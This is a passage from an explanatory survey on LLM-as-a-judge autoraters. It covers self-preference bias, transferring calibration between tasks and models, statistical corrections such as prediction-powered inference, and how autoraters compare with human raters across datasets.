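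Roytburg and colleagues' control would show no self-preference here, because the autorater treats both models alike on every question. The ratio in Pombal and colleagues' main results would be 4, because the autorater accepts 50 per cent of its own mistakes and 12.5 per cent of the rival's. Both results are correct. A researcher who wants to know whether authorship itself affects the verdict needs the control, but someone reading a leaderboard is misled by 7.5 points whether or not authorship is the cause.

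The studies mostly agree where they overlap. With matched failures, self-preference shrinks or disappears for many models but remains for some strong ones. There is no reason to expect effects of equal size, because the studies tested almost entirely different models and because Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference in pairwise choices than with yes-or-no criteria.

The studies differ more on whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict made models less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit with the control in place. Pombal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval at several levels of reasoning effort. As effort increased, its accuracy rose from 84 to 92 per cent, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. Reasoning evidently helped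 it recognise other models' mistakes more than its own.

### When the autorater never grades itself

FLAMe and FARE only produce verdicts, so they can't show self-preference in the strict sense of favouring their own answers. This also removes the effect of labelling an answer in the prompt as the judge's own. The judges can still resemble the models they evaluate, because each was trained from a general model (from Google, OpenAI or Alibaba), and other models in the same families write answers.

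In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured what is left when no model grades its own outputs. Models from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from all four families in both orders, producing 9,312 verdicts. Each answer scores 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, and a pair also counts as a tie when the two orders produce different winners.

| Family | Score from its own family's judge | That judge's average score for other families | Average score from the other judges |
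|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 |

Comparing the first column with the last holds the answers fixed and changes only the judge. The advantage is then 0.076 for both Qwen and Yi, 0.084 for Gemma and 0.034 for Llama. Comparing the first two columns instead gives 0.160 for Qwen and −0.004 for Yi, which makes the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge fair. These results mostly reflect answer quality, with which they had a correlation of 0.95 across the four families. Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

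A judge model may favour its own family's answers because it detects real merits that other judges miss. To test this, Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts to a regression, and the family effect didn't shrink. The check is useful but rough, since their two human raters agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. These figures may also understate the effect. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner for 55 per cent of pairs, and counting those pairs as ties removes any family preference from them.

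Familiar wording could explain why judges favour text from their own model family. They assigned such text about twice the probability per token, and adding this probability to the regression reduced the family coefficient by 61 per cent. Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish a cause, but it fits another result from the story-element test by Chae and colleagues, in which models had no wording of their own. Without labels, self-preference disappeared, leaving a slight effect in the opposite direction.

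Shared training data can also lead a judge to favour a model. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favoured models trained on text that the judges had generated. Li and colleagues' autoraters learned from Gemini's verdicts, so they may have inherited any bias Gemini has toward its own style. An autorater is also likely to fail on the same questions as the model it grades if both come from the same base, which can produce the 7.5-point advantage in the earlier example without any bias toward a style.

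Awuni and colleagues' comparison would show how much of a model's preference for its own family remains after training. A developer could have FARE-20B, the untrained gpt-oss-20B and autoraters from other families grade the same answers, including some from OpenAI models. If FARE-20B scores the OpenAI answers higher than the unrelated autoraters do, but by less than gpt-oss-20B does, training has reduced the family preference without removing it. Human verdicts on a sample of the answers would help rule out the possibility that the OpenAI answers are better in ways the unrelated autoraters missed.

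## Experiments on carrying calibration to new tasks and new models

An overconfident or biased autorater can still be useful if the developer corrects its scores with labelled cases. Labels are expensive, so developers want to fit a correction once and keep using it. They might apply a recalibration function fitted on one task to another task, or use one estimate of the autorater's error rates to compare several models. Experiments from 2026 show that both kinds of reuse often fail.

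### 1,176 transfers between eight tasks

Afrin and Shihab tested the reuse of calibration across tasks with thirteen autoraters. Eight were open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, four were stronger open models with 7 to 9 billion, and one was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The eight tasks were school maths, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, two sets of yes-or-no questions, summaries, Python programs, and questions that invite common misconceptions.

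A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered the 40 items in each task. The autorater received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and wrote a number from 0 to 1 for how correct the answer was. For each transfer, Afrin and Shihab fitted a recalibration function on 24 items from the source task and tested it on 24 items from the target task. The target's other 16 items represented the small labelled sample a developer might collect. Eight autoraters were each tested on 56 ordered pairs of tasks, which makes 448 transfers. The other five autoraters add 280, and repeating the first 448 with answers from Llama-3.2-1B brings the total to 1,176.

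The main comparison is between temperature scaling, which fits one constant, and Platt scaling, which fits two:

σ(a × logit(s) + b), with a ≥ 0

Agnihotri and Kapoor used the same formula for their mathematics autorater. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, the formula turns a score of 0.9 into 0.52 and 0.5 into 0.27. The constant b lets Platt scaling correct an autorater whose scores are too high overall, which temperature scaling can't do.

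The harm rate is the share of transfers in which recalibration gives a worse Brier score on the target task than the raw scores do. The table covers the eight smaller autoraters.

| Method | Labels used for fitting | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate, Qwen's answers | Harm rate, Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 24 from the source | −0.147 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Platt | 24 from the source | −0.052 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
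| Temperature | 24 from each of the seven other tasks | −0.163 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Temperature | 16 from the target | −0.171 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Platt | 16 from the target | −0.136 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

(The Brier changes are for Qwen's answers.)

In their abstract, Afrin and Shihab compare a harm rate of 0.09 for temperature scaling on target labels with 0.34 for Platt scaling on source labels. That comparison changes both the method and the labels. Target labels lower the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.12 with Platt scaling, but only from 0.13 to 0.09 with temperature scaling, where the 95 per cent intervals (0.02 to 0.26 and 0.00 to 0.24) overlap almost completely. So a developer with no target labels does fairly well by choosing temperature scaling.

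### Why the second constant does harm

The raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 an autorater would get by always answering 0.5. The best method in the table lowers the average only to 0.243, so most of the improvement comes from making very overconfident scores less extreme, and little from telling good answers from bad ones. The raw scores' AUROC was 0.61, not far above chance.

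This starting point suggests why temperature scaling is safer, although Afrin and Shihab don't make the argument. A very high temperature moves every score to 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 on any task. When a is close to zero, as it was in 20 per cent of the source fits, Platt scaling instead moves every score to the share of correct answers on the source task. If 90 per cent of answers were correct on the source and 30 per cent are correct on the target, a constant score of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57.

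Stronger autoraters have better raw scores, so a bad correction can do them more harm. The four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an average raw Brier score of 0.299. Platt scaling fitted on the source raised it by 0.018 and did harm in 55 per cent of transfers, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 target labels lowered it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232, and its score rose by 0.052 with the source fit and fell by 0.052 with the target fit. This is consistent with stronger autoraters being easier to harm, but one model and 56 transfers can't establish a trend. Since developers mostly use strong autoraters, target labels probably matter more in practice than the table suggests.

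Better probabilities also didn't lead to better decisions. Afrin and Shihab simulated a rule that accepts an answer if its score is at least 0.5 and otherwise abstains, with a penalty of 0.5 for abstaining. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks cut the share of accepted answers from 74 to 37 per cent and raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728. Always abstaining would have given a lower average penalty, 0.5. A developer who recalibrates an autorater should therefore also choose the threshold again.

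### Warning signs that need few labels

In theory, transfers with the same accuracy gap can have opposite outcomes, and in the experiment the gap was a weak predictor of the outcome. The correlation between the gap and the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25 (95 per cent interval −0.09 to 0.55), and with Llama's answers it was 0.09 (−0.11 to 0.34). Estimating the gap from the same labels used to measure the outcome would have raised the first correlation to 0.44, which could have made the gap look useful.

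The autorater's Brier score on the 16 labelled target items was a better guide. When the raw score was 0.1 worse, the recalibrated score was 0.027 worse on average, and the relation held for both answering models. However, a developer who has those 16 labels can use them to fit the temperature. The formal rejection test that Afrin and Shihab derive is not an adequate substitute, because it caught only 13 per cent of the bad recalibrations on simulated data with 1,024 labels per task.

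Importance weighting, which gives more weight to source items that resemble the target, left the average Brier score on the real tasks unchanged at 0.362. On artificial data built so that weighting should help, the same code lowered the score from 0.324 to 0.256, so the code worked. The real tasks had too little in common. A classifier that saw only the words of the questions could usually tell source from target perfectly, and reweighting maths problems does not make them resemble summaries. Weighting might do better between closer tasks, such as two kinds of customer question.

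### Forty items and no human raters

The number 1,176 overstates the evidence because the same eight tasks and thirteen autoraters recur throughout. With 24 test items, the result of a single transfer is mostly noise. However, ten different random splits of the items gave similar overall results, with a harm rate of at most 0.16 for temperature scaling on target labels. Across these splits, the correlation with the accuracy gap ranged from 0.21 to 0.45 for Qwen's answers and from −0.08 to 0.20 for Llama's.

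Rules rather than people decided whether the answers were correct, for example by comparing the final number or running unit tests. These rules work well for maths and code but badly for summaries. For 65 per cent of the summaries, the word-overlap rule was indecisive and a 1.5B model decided instead, so some of the autoraters' apparent errors may not be real errors. The autoraters also wrote their scores as text, which a change to the prompt could make unreadable. One rewording did this to 59 per cent of Gemma-2's outputs, and each of those counted as 0.5.

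The results therefore apply most directly to small autoraters that check short answers against a reference. The experiment does not test preferences between two responses. The tasks were also very different from one another, so the harm rates may overstate the risk of carrying calibration between similar tasks.

### Correcting an average score

Many developers use an autorater only to estimate what share of a model's answers is correct, and miscalibration affects that estimate too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a correction that epidemiologists developed in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. The correction requires the autorater's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of incorrect answers it rejects).

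If the true accuracy is θ, the autorater accepts some correct answers and, by mistake, some incorrect ones:

raw score = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.8 and a raw score of 0.62, the corrected accuracy is 0.42/0.70 = 0.60, so the raw score was slightly too high. For a model with a true accuracy of 0.90, the raw score would be too low, at 0.81 + 0.02 = 0.83. The denominator, 0.70, is known as Youden's J. Differences between models' raw scores are their real differences multiplied by J, so a real difference of 30 points appears as 21.

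The shrinkage can be much worse. *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, from the AICET group at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models judged one another's feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. The judges accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. If the rates were exactly 96 and 25 per cent, J would be 0.21. A model whose feedback is valid 90 per cent of the time would then get a raw score of 0.94, and one whose feedback is valid 70 per cent of the time would get 0.90.

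AICET compared several remedies by their largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback. A majority vote of all 14 autoraters had an error of 14.8 per cent. Treating feedback as invalid whenever at least four autoraters rejected it lowered the error to 2.8 per cent. A regression that estimates each autorater's two rates from human annotations on five models' feedback lowered it to 1.2 per cent. The annotations took about 200 hours of work and cover only six models, so each test of the regression uses just one model.

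The same correction can be used for marks on a scale, but it requires the probability that the autorater gives each mark for each true mark, which makes a table of 36 numbers for six categories. In a simulation of 1,000 paper reviews, the autorater gave "weak accept" to 312 papers when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced the estimate to 265. If a true mark is rare, many cases must be labeled to estimate its column of the table, because only cases with that true mark contribute to it.

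### How a shared correction favours the wrong model

Sensitivity and specificity describe the autorater's behaviour on a particular set of answers. Suppose the model in the first example, with its true accuracy of 0.60, has a rival with a true accuracy of 0.57. The rival's mistakes are harder to spot, so the autorater's specificity on its answers is 0.7 instead of 0.8. The rival's raw score is

0.57 × 0.9 + 0.43 × 0.3 = 0.642

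Correcting this figure with the rival's own specificity would give 0.57. A developer who reuses the first model's labels instead gets (0.642 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 0.63 and concludes that the rival is better.

Such differences between models are realistic. In Pombal and colleagues' code tests, GPT-5's specificity was 0.62 on its own answers and 0.98 on other models'.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of the error. For a model with true accuracy θ, corrected with rates from another model's answers, it is

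error = [θ × difference in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × difference in specificity] / J

Each difference is the model's own rate minus the borrowed one, and J comes from the borrowed rates. In the example, the error is 0.43 × 0.1/0.7 = 0.06, twice the real gap between the models. A specificity of 0.75 would have been enough to erase the better model's lead. Borrowing rates is especially risky with weak autoraters, because the error is divided by J, which is small for them. With the J of 0.21 from the programming study, the same change in specificity would cause an error of 0.20.

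The formula also implies that a shared correction cannot fix a wrong ranking. When two models have the same rates, the gap between their corrected scores is the gap between their raw scores divided by J. As long as J is positive, the order stays the same and the gap grows. In the example, the rival led by 0.022 on raw scores and by 0.031 after correction.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach starts from human labels on a random sample of the model's own answers, and uses the autorater to make up for the luck of the draw. Statisticians introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. In its tuned form, the estimate is

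human average on the sample + λ × (autorater's average on all answers − autorater's average on the sample)

Suppose people accept 63 of 100 sampled answers, while the autorater accepts 66 of them but only 62 per cent of all the answers. The sample probably contains slightly too many good answers, so the estimate should be lower than 63 per cent. The original form of the method subtracts the full four-point difference between the autorater's two rates (λ = 1), which gives 59 per cent. The tuned form chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the autorater has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and the evaluated model's true accuracy is 0.60, the best λ is about 0.71, which gives 60 per cent. If the autorater's verdicts are unrelated to people's, λ falls to zero and the estimate is the human average.

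Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this method has a lower variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction in large samples, even with λ fixed at 1. Their formulas give the size of this difference for the same autorater. The table assumes a random sample of labelled answers and an unlimited number of unlabelled ones.

| Method | Variance multiplied by the number of labels | Labels for a 95% margin of ±5 points |
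|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.240 | 369 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 0.241 | 370 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 0.140 | 215 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 0.120 | 185 |

With this autorater, the sensitivity and specificity correction is no more precise than using the human labels alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reports a similar result for real autoraters. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the correction can be more precise than human labels alone. None of the seven autoraters, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough on votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier for it.

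The older correction's one advantage is that it tolerates a change in accuracy between the labelled answers and the new ones. For example, suppose an autorater has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If 75 per cent of the labelled answers are correct, it accepts 75 per cent of them and so appears unbiased. If only 50 per cent of the new answers are correct, it accepts 60 per cent. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 then gives an estimate of 0.60, while the older correction gives the true value of 0.50. This advantage holds only if both of the autorater's error rates are the same on the labelled and new answers. Labelling a random sample of the new answers removes the problem for either method.

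A developer also cannot save labels by applying prediction-powered inference to a new model with an old model's labels. Fiedler shows that the estimate is then unbiased only if λ equals 1/J. At that value, the formula becomes the sensitivity and specificity correction, so differences between models affect it in the same way.

### Two models on four subjects

Fiedler compared the methods on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, using its answer key in place of human labels. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. An autorater then read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and judged whether it led to the correct option. A random third of the questions served as labelled cases. For the shared correction, Fiedler used labels only for Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were the model in use and Gemma a new candidate.

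The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with Mistral Large as the autorater. The last two columns use labels for both models.

| Subject | True gap | Raw gap | Shared correction | Separate corrections | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.037 | −0.007 |
| Biology | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | −0.002 | +0.142 |
| Law | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 | −0.130 | +0.011 |
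| Engineering | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 | −0.073 | +0.047 |

The shared correction is further from the truth than the raw scores in every row. In biology, its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.49 to −0.19, so a developer would confidently reject the better model. A second autorater, Gemma 4 31B, gave −0.218 for biology, also with an interval well below zero. The cause was a difference in sensitivity, as Mistral Large accepted 99 per cent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 per cent of Gemma's. Some of those rejections may have been fair, since a model can pick the right option after poor reasoning, and the answer key records only the option.

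Separate corrections remove the systematic error but are too noisy to be useful. Their intervals are three to eleven times as wide as those of prediction-powered inference, and the one for biology runs from −0.64 to +0.53. Prediction-powered inference comes closest to the truth in three of the four subjects, not counting the raw score in law, which was accurate by chance. Its biology estimate has the right sign but is too high, and its interval of 0.09 to 0.20 excludes the true value of 0.048. The second autorater gave nearly the same result, but this isn't independent confirmation because both estimates use the same random split of the questions, so an unrepresentative set of labelled questions would affect both.

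Fiedler proposes two warning signs, a low J and a difference in J between the models being judged. Both appeared in biology, where Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Passing a check for these signs does not guarantee that the shared correction is reliable. In maths the difference in J was not statistically clear, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead with an interval that excluded zero.

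The difference in J can also be zero when a shared correction is wrong. If sensitivity is 0.1 higher for one model and specificity is 0.1 lower, J is the same for both, but the two changes add up in the formula for the error. Something similar happened in engineering, where specificity was clearly lower for Gemma (0.64) than for Qwen (0.80), while sensitivity was slightly higher. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction was off by 0.20. Fiedler also asks developers to report sensitivity and specificity separately, and comparing each rate between models is the better check. Both checks need labels for every model, which removes most of the saving from sharing a correction.

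Another option, suggested in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, is to estimate the rates separately for groups of answers, such as short and long ones, correct each group's score, and then average the results. This would help if two models differed only in how long their answers are, but not if one model's mistakes were harder to spot at any length, as in the example with specificities of 0.8 and 0.7.

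### How many human labels are enough

Sixteen labels were enough to fit a temperature because there is only one constant to estimate and the raw scores were so poorly calibrated. But 16 labels are far too few to show that the adjusted scores are calibrated, because a share of correct answers estimated from them has a standard error of up to 0.125.

Correcting an average score takes more labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval shorter than 0.1. With the example's sensitivity of 0.9, specificity of 0.7 and raw score of 0.3, the corrected accuracy is exactly zero. Accuracy can't be negative, so the lower half of the interval is cut off. For a raw score of 0.5, the same variance formula requires nearly 900 labels for an interval that short, divided equally between correct and incorrect answers. The paper also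 gives a way to divide the labels unequally, which shortens the interval somewhat, but a developer often can't tell whether an answer is correct until someone has labelled it.

Correcting scores with too few labels can be worse than not correcting them. The same paper ranked six chatbots by win rate on Chatbot Arena and compared the ranking with that from human votes, over 100 random splits of the data. With Gemini 3 Flash as the autorater, the raw scores never gave the right order, while the corrected scores did so 37 per cent of the time. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores were right 86 per cent of the time and the corrected scores only 46 per cent, because the correction added noise to an order that was already good. When the share of labelled cases rose from 10 to 40 per cent, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too: the corrected scores were right 75 per cent of the time and the raw scores 61 per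 cent.

For prediction-powered inference, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 labels for each model or prompt under comparison and sets an absolute minimum of 15. The benefit of adding an autorater depends on ρ, the correlation between its scores and people's:

effective labels = n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

where n is the number of labelled answers and N the total. With 50 labels among 1,000 answers, a ρ² of 0.4 makes the labels worth about 81, and a ρ² of 0.6 makes them worth about 116. Arawjo advises against using an autorater with a ρ² below 0.2, because in simulations the gain could be as small as 6 per cent.

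Thirty labels are enough for the method to work but too few to detect small differences between models. With a ρ² of 0.4 and 1,000 answers, they give the same precision as about 49 labels, so the margin of error for a model with 60 per cent accuracy is about 14 percentage points. Detecting a three-point lead takes many times more labels, although fewer are needed if both models answer the same questions.

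An autorater that agrees closely with people can still need correction. Arawjo simulated a biased autorater scoring equally good systems, and ran ordinary significance tests on its raw scores. With a five-point scale, the tests most often found a false difference when a standard agreement statistic was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because random errors can hide a small bias towards one system, and an otherwise accurate autorater makes fewer of them, so the same bias becomes statistically significant.

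In one of Arawjo's constructed examples, an autorater favours long answers and a new prompt makes answers shorter. The new prompt improves quality by 1.5 points out of 25, but the autorater's raw scores on 60 pairs show a change of −0.08. With 15 human labels for each version, prediction-powered inference estimates a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The developer does not need to identify the length bias, but must choose the answers to label at random. The developer also must not reuse labels that were used to improve the autorater's prompt, because the autorater will make fewer mistakes on those answers than on new ones.

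## Comparisons with human raters, by task and by group

The corrections for an autorater's scores treat human labels as the truth, but people often disagree. The rate at which an autorater agrees with people therefore means little without the rate at which people agree with one another, which researchers call the human ceiling. This ceiling is close to 100 per cent on some tasks and barely above chance on others.

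### Pass/fail checks on professional work

Models and human raters agree most when the criteria leave little to opinion. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks, such as tracing staff movements through charts and producing a ranked spreadsheet. Experts wrote an average of 71 pass/fail criteria per task, each stating the expected value or property. The autorater, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, can render the finished files and inspect their formulas. To test it, three experts graded one piece of work for each of 50 tasks. The autorater agreed with an expert on 96.2 per cent of criteria, and two experts agreed with each other on 99.8 per cent.

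Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because most criteria pass. Two graders who handed out passes at random, at the rates in the study, would agree 57.6 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1:

κ = (0.962 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576) = 0.91

Singh and colleagues' autorater disagrees with an expert on 3.8 per cent of criteria, 19 times the 0.2 per cent on which experts disagree with each other. They also report that the autorater reaches 96.4 per cent of the human level, which makes this gap look smaller than it is. Since the experts almost always agree, nearly all of the autorater's disagreements with them are mistakes. It passed 7.1 per cent of the criteria that the experts marked as failed, for example by crediting a correct value when the work had committed to a different one, and failed 2.1 per cent of those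 they marked as passed. The test covered only heavily weighted criteria, so the rates may differ for minor formatting checks.

An autorater can agree with people less often than another autorater does and still be closer to the human level for its task. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an autorater and six people labelled chatbot responses for violations of a rubric. The autorater agreed with people 86.7 per cent of the time (κ = 0.71), and people agreed with each other 88.9 per cent of the time (κ = 0.76). The human figure comes from 90 comparisons and has a standard error of about three points, so the test can't distinguish this autorater from another person.

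The level of agreement among human raters helps to explain why an autorater disagrees with them. The nine human raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. If an autorater disagrees with raters this consistent, inconsistency among the raters is unlikely to be the main reason.

### Images and writing

Agreement falls sharply when quality is a matter of taste. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with chatbots on three tasks: recreating a target image, writing a message to an employer, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials. GPT-5 scored all the results, and three people scored 54 results from each task. The first two columns of figures below are rank correlations from the paper. The last two are calculated from the first using the formulas explained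 below.

| Task | Two people | Autorater and the average of three people | Another person and that average | Ideal autorater and that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Message | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Initials | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Morabito and colleagues average each of the first two columns, get 0.30 for both, and conclude that the autorater agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This comparison favours the autorater, because the average of three people is a less noisy target than one person. If two people's scores have a correlation of ρ, another person like them would have this correlation with the average of three:

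ρ / √((1 + 2ρ)/3)

By that standard, the autorater did slightly better than a person on images and much worse on both writing tasks. With 54 results per task, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.14, so either writing result alone could be due to chance.

A good autorater can exceed the "human ceiling", the level at which people agree among themselves, because that ceiling is the performance of an ordinary rater. Each person's score combines a view that the raters share with that person's own tastes and slips. An ideal autorater would score by the shared view alone, so its correlation would be √ρ with one person (0.62 for images) and √(3ρ/(1 + 2ρ)) with the average of three. Morabito and colleagues argue that nobody can expect an autorater to agree with people more than people agree among themselves, but their own image result suggests otherwise.

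A fair comparison holds out one person at a time and tests that person and the autorater against the others. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with 36 people who rated how well advertisements fitted their place in a chatbot's answer. A GPT-5 autorater correlated more strongly with the group average than 29 of the 36 people did.

### One test on twenty datasets

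In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) present a method for deciding whether an autorater can replace a human rater. They draw three human labels for each item, replace one at random with the autorater's label, and measure agreement before and after with Krippendorff's alpha. The autorater passes if a statistical test shows that disagreement has risen by less than 10 per cent. The method suits crowdsourced data because it doesn't need the same people to label every item.

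The researchers tested 18 models on datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step reasoning, the autoraters passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Counting each autorater's best prompt raises the figure to 95, but trying several prompts on the same test also makes a lucky pass more likely.

The next table shows seven of the datasets, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the autorater. When one label in three comes from the autorater, two of the three pairs of labels include that label. The last column uses this to estimate how well the autorater agrees with a single person. The estimate is approximate because replacing labels also changes the level of chance agreement.

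| Dataset | Three people | Two people and the autorater | Autorater and one person (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| MultiPref (preferences between answers) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| ChaosNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| DICES-350 (safety of conversations) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
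| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.06 | −0.07 |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

How much people agree on a task doesn't predict how well an autorater does on it. People agree almost perfectly on the loneliness data, but every autorater failed on it. Gemini did no better than chance on persuasion, even though it outperformed people on preferences between answers, where they agree slightly less. A developer therefore can't assume that an autorater will do well on a task because people agree on it, or that results from one task will hold for another that seems equally subjective.

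Omar and colleagues checked the test on photographs with known labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. In simulations, however, an autorater that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so they recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement is below 0.2 in most of their datasets on preferences between generated images, videos or speech.

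### Why high agreement is not calibration

The *MKA* autorater gives a pass or a fail with no probability attached. A developer could attach one by counting how often a pass was right in the study, which was about 96 per cent of the time. That probability holds only for work of similar quality. Suppose a weaker model meets 20 per cent of the criteria instead of 66 per cent, and the autorater makes its two kinds of mistake at the same rates as before. The share of passes that are right is then

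(0.2 × 0.979) / (0.2 × 0.979 + 0.8 × 0.071) = 0.78

Agreement with the experts would fall only from 96 to 94 per cent, so someone who tracked agreement alone could miss that a pass had become much less trustworthy.

A study of depression ratings shows the same problem with real scores. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, applied 880 autoraters to transcripts of 189 interviews. Each autorater combined one of 11 open models with a prompt, an answer format and a way of computing the score. The autoraters rated people instead of model outputs, and Lin compared their ratings with the participants' own answers to a standard questionnaire, on which a score of 10 or more counts as a positive screen.

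The choice of model explained 30.0 per cent of the variance in the scores, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5 per cent. Typical autoraters built on Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B both ranked people well, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.80, but they flagged very different numbers of people. Out of 100 people, of whom 30 would screen positive, the Qwen autorater would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while the Mistral autorater would flag 80 and miss one. Reversing the letters on the answer options, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

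Larger models ranked the participants better but were no better calibrated. Among autoraters with an AUROC of at least 0.70, two chosen at random gave opposite decisions for 40 per cent of participants. Lin then used 40 labelled participants to reset each autorater's threshold so that it flagged about the right share of people. This raised accuracy from 61 to 75 per cent and reduced the disagreement to 20 per cent. The remaining disagreement was about which people to flag, and a new threshold can't change how an autorater ranks people.

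The correction worked only partly on 86 new interviews. Subtracting each autorater's average error, as measured on the first set, cut the median share of participants flagged from 51 to 23 per cent, but the correct share was 34 per cent. Reusing the reset thresholds gave 37 per cent. As in Afrin and Shihab's transfers between tasks, the result depended on the type of correction.

### When autoraters agree with one another

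Human labels are expensive, so some developers run several autoraters and trust a verdict when they agree. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that trust is justified. Five autoraters and three people scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. "Task quality" covers requirements that a rater can verify. The first three columns of figures show average correlations between pairs of raters.

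| Criterion | Two people | Autorater and person | Two autoraters | Average autorater and average person (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

On task quality, the autoraters reach 88 per cent of the human level. They reach only 58 per cent on linguistic acceptability and 66 per cent on hallucinations, even though they agree with one another about as much as people do. Mukherjee and colleagues class both criteria as subjective. That is debatable for hallucinations, since a claim is usually either invented or not, though a rater may lack the knowledge to check it.

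These figures all compare one rater with one other rater. If Mukherjee and colleagues had compared each autorater with the average of the three people, its correlation on task quality would have been 0.52, and it would have appeared better than a person, at 0.47. The paper's title comes from the angles between sets of scores, whose cosines are the correlations.

The last column estimates the correlation between the average rating of a very large number of autoraters and that of a very large number of people like those in the study. It divides the correlation between an autorater and a person by √(correlation between two autoraters × correlation between two people). Averaging removes raters' individual errors but leaves the errors they share. On linguistic acceptability, one autorater has a correlation of 0.21 with a person. Averaging five autoraters would raise this to about 0.30, and averaging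 an unlimited number would raise it to 0.35. That is not enough to replace people, because the average of an unlimited number of people would reach 0.60.

Training on human ratings also had a limited effect. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned three models on human labels for a second dataset of medical advice. The spread of the models' scores grew from about a third of the human spread to slightly above it, but their average correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. The dataset merges its annotators' ratings into one reference, so nobody can tell how high the correlation could have gone.

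### A method that relies on consensus

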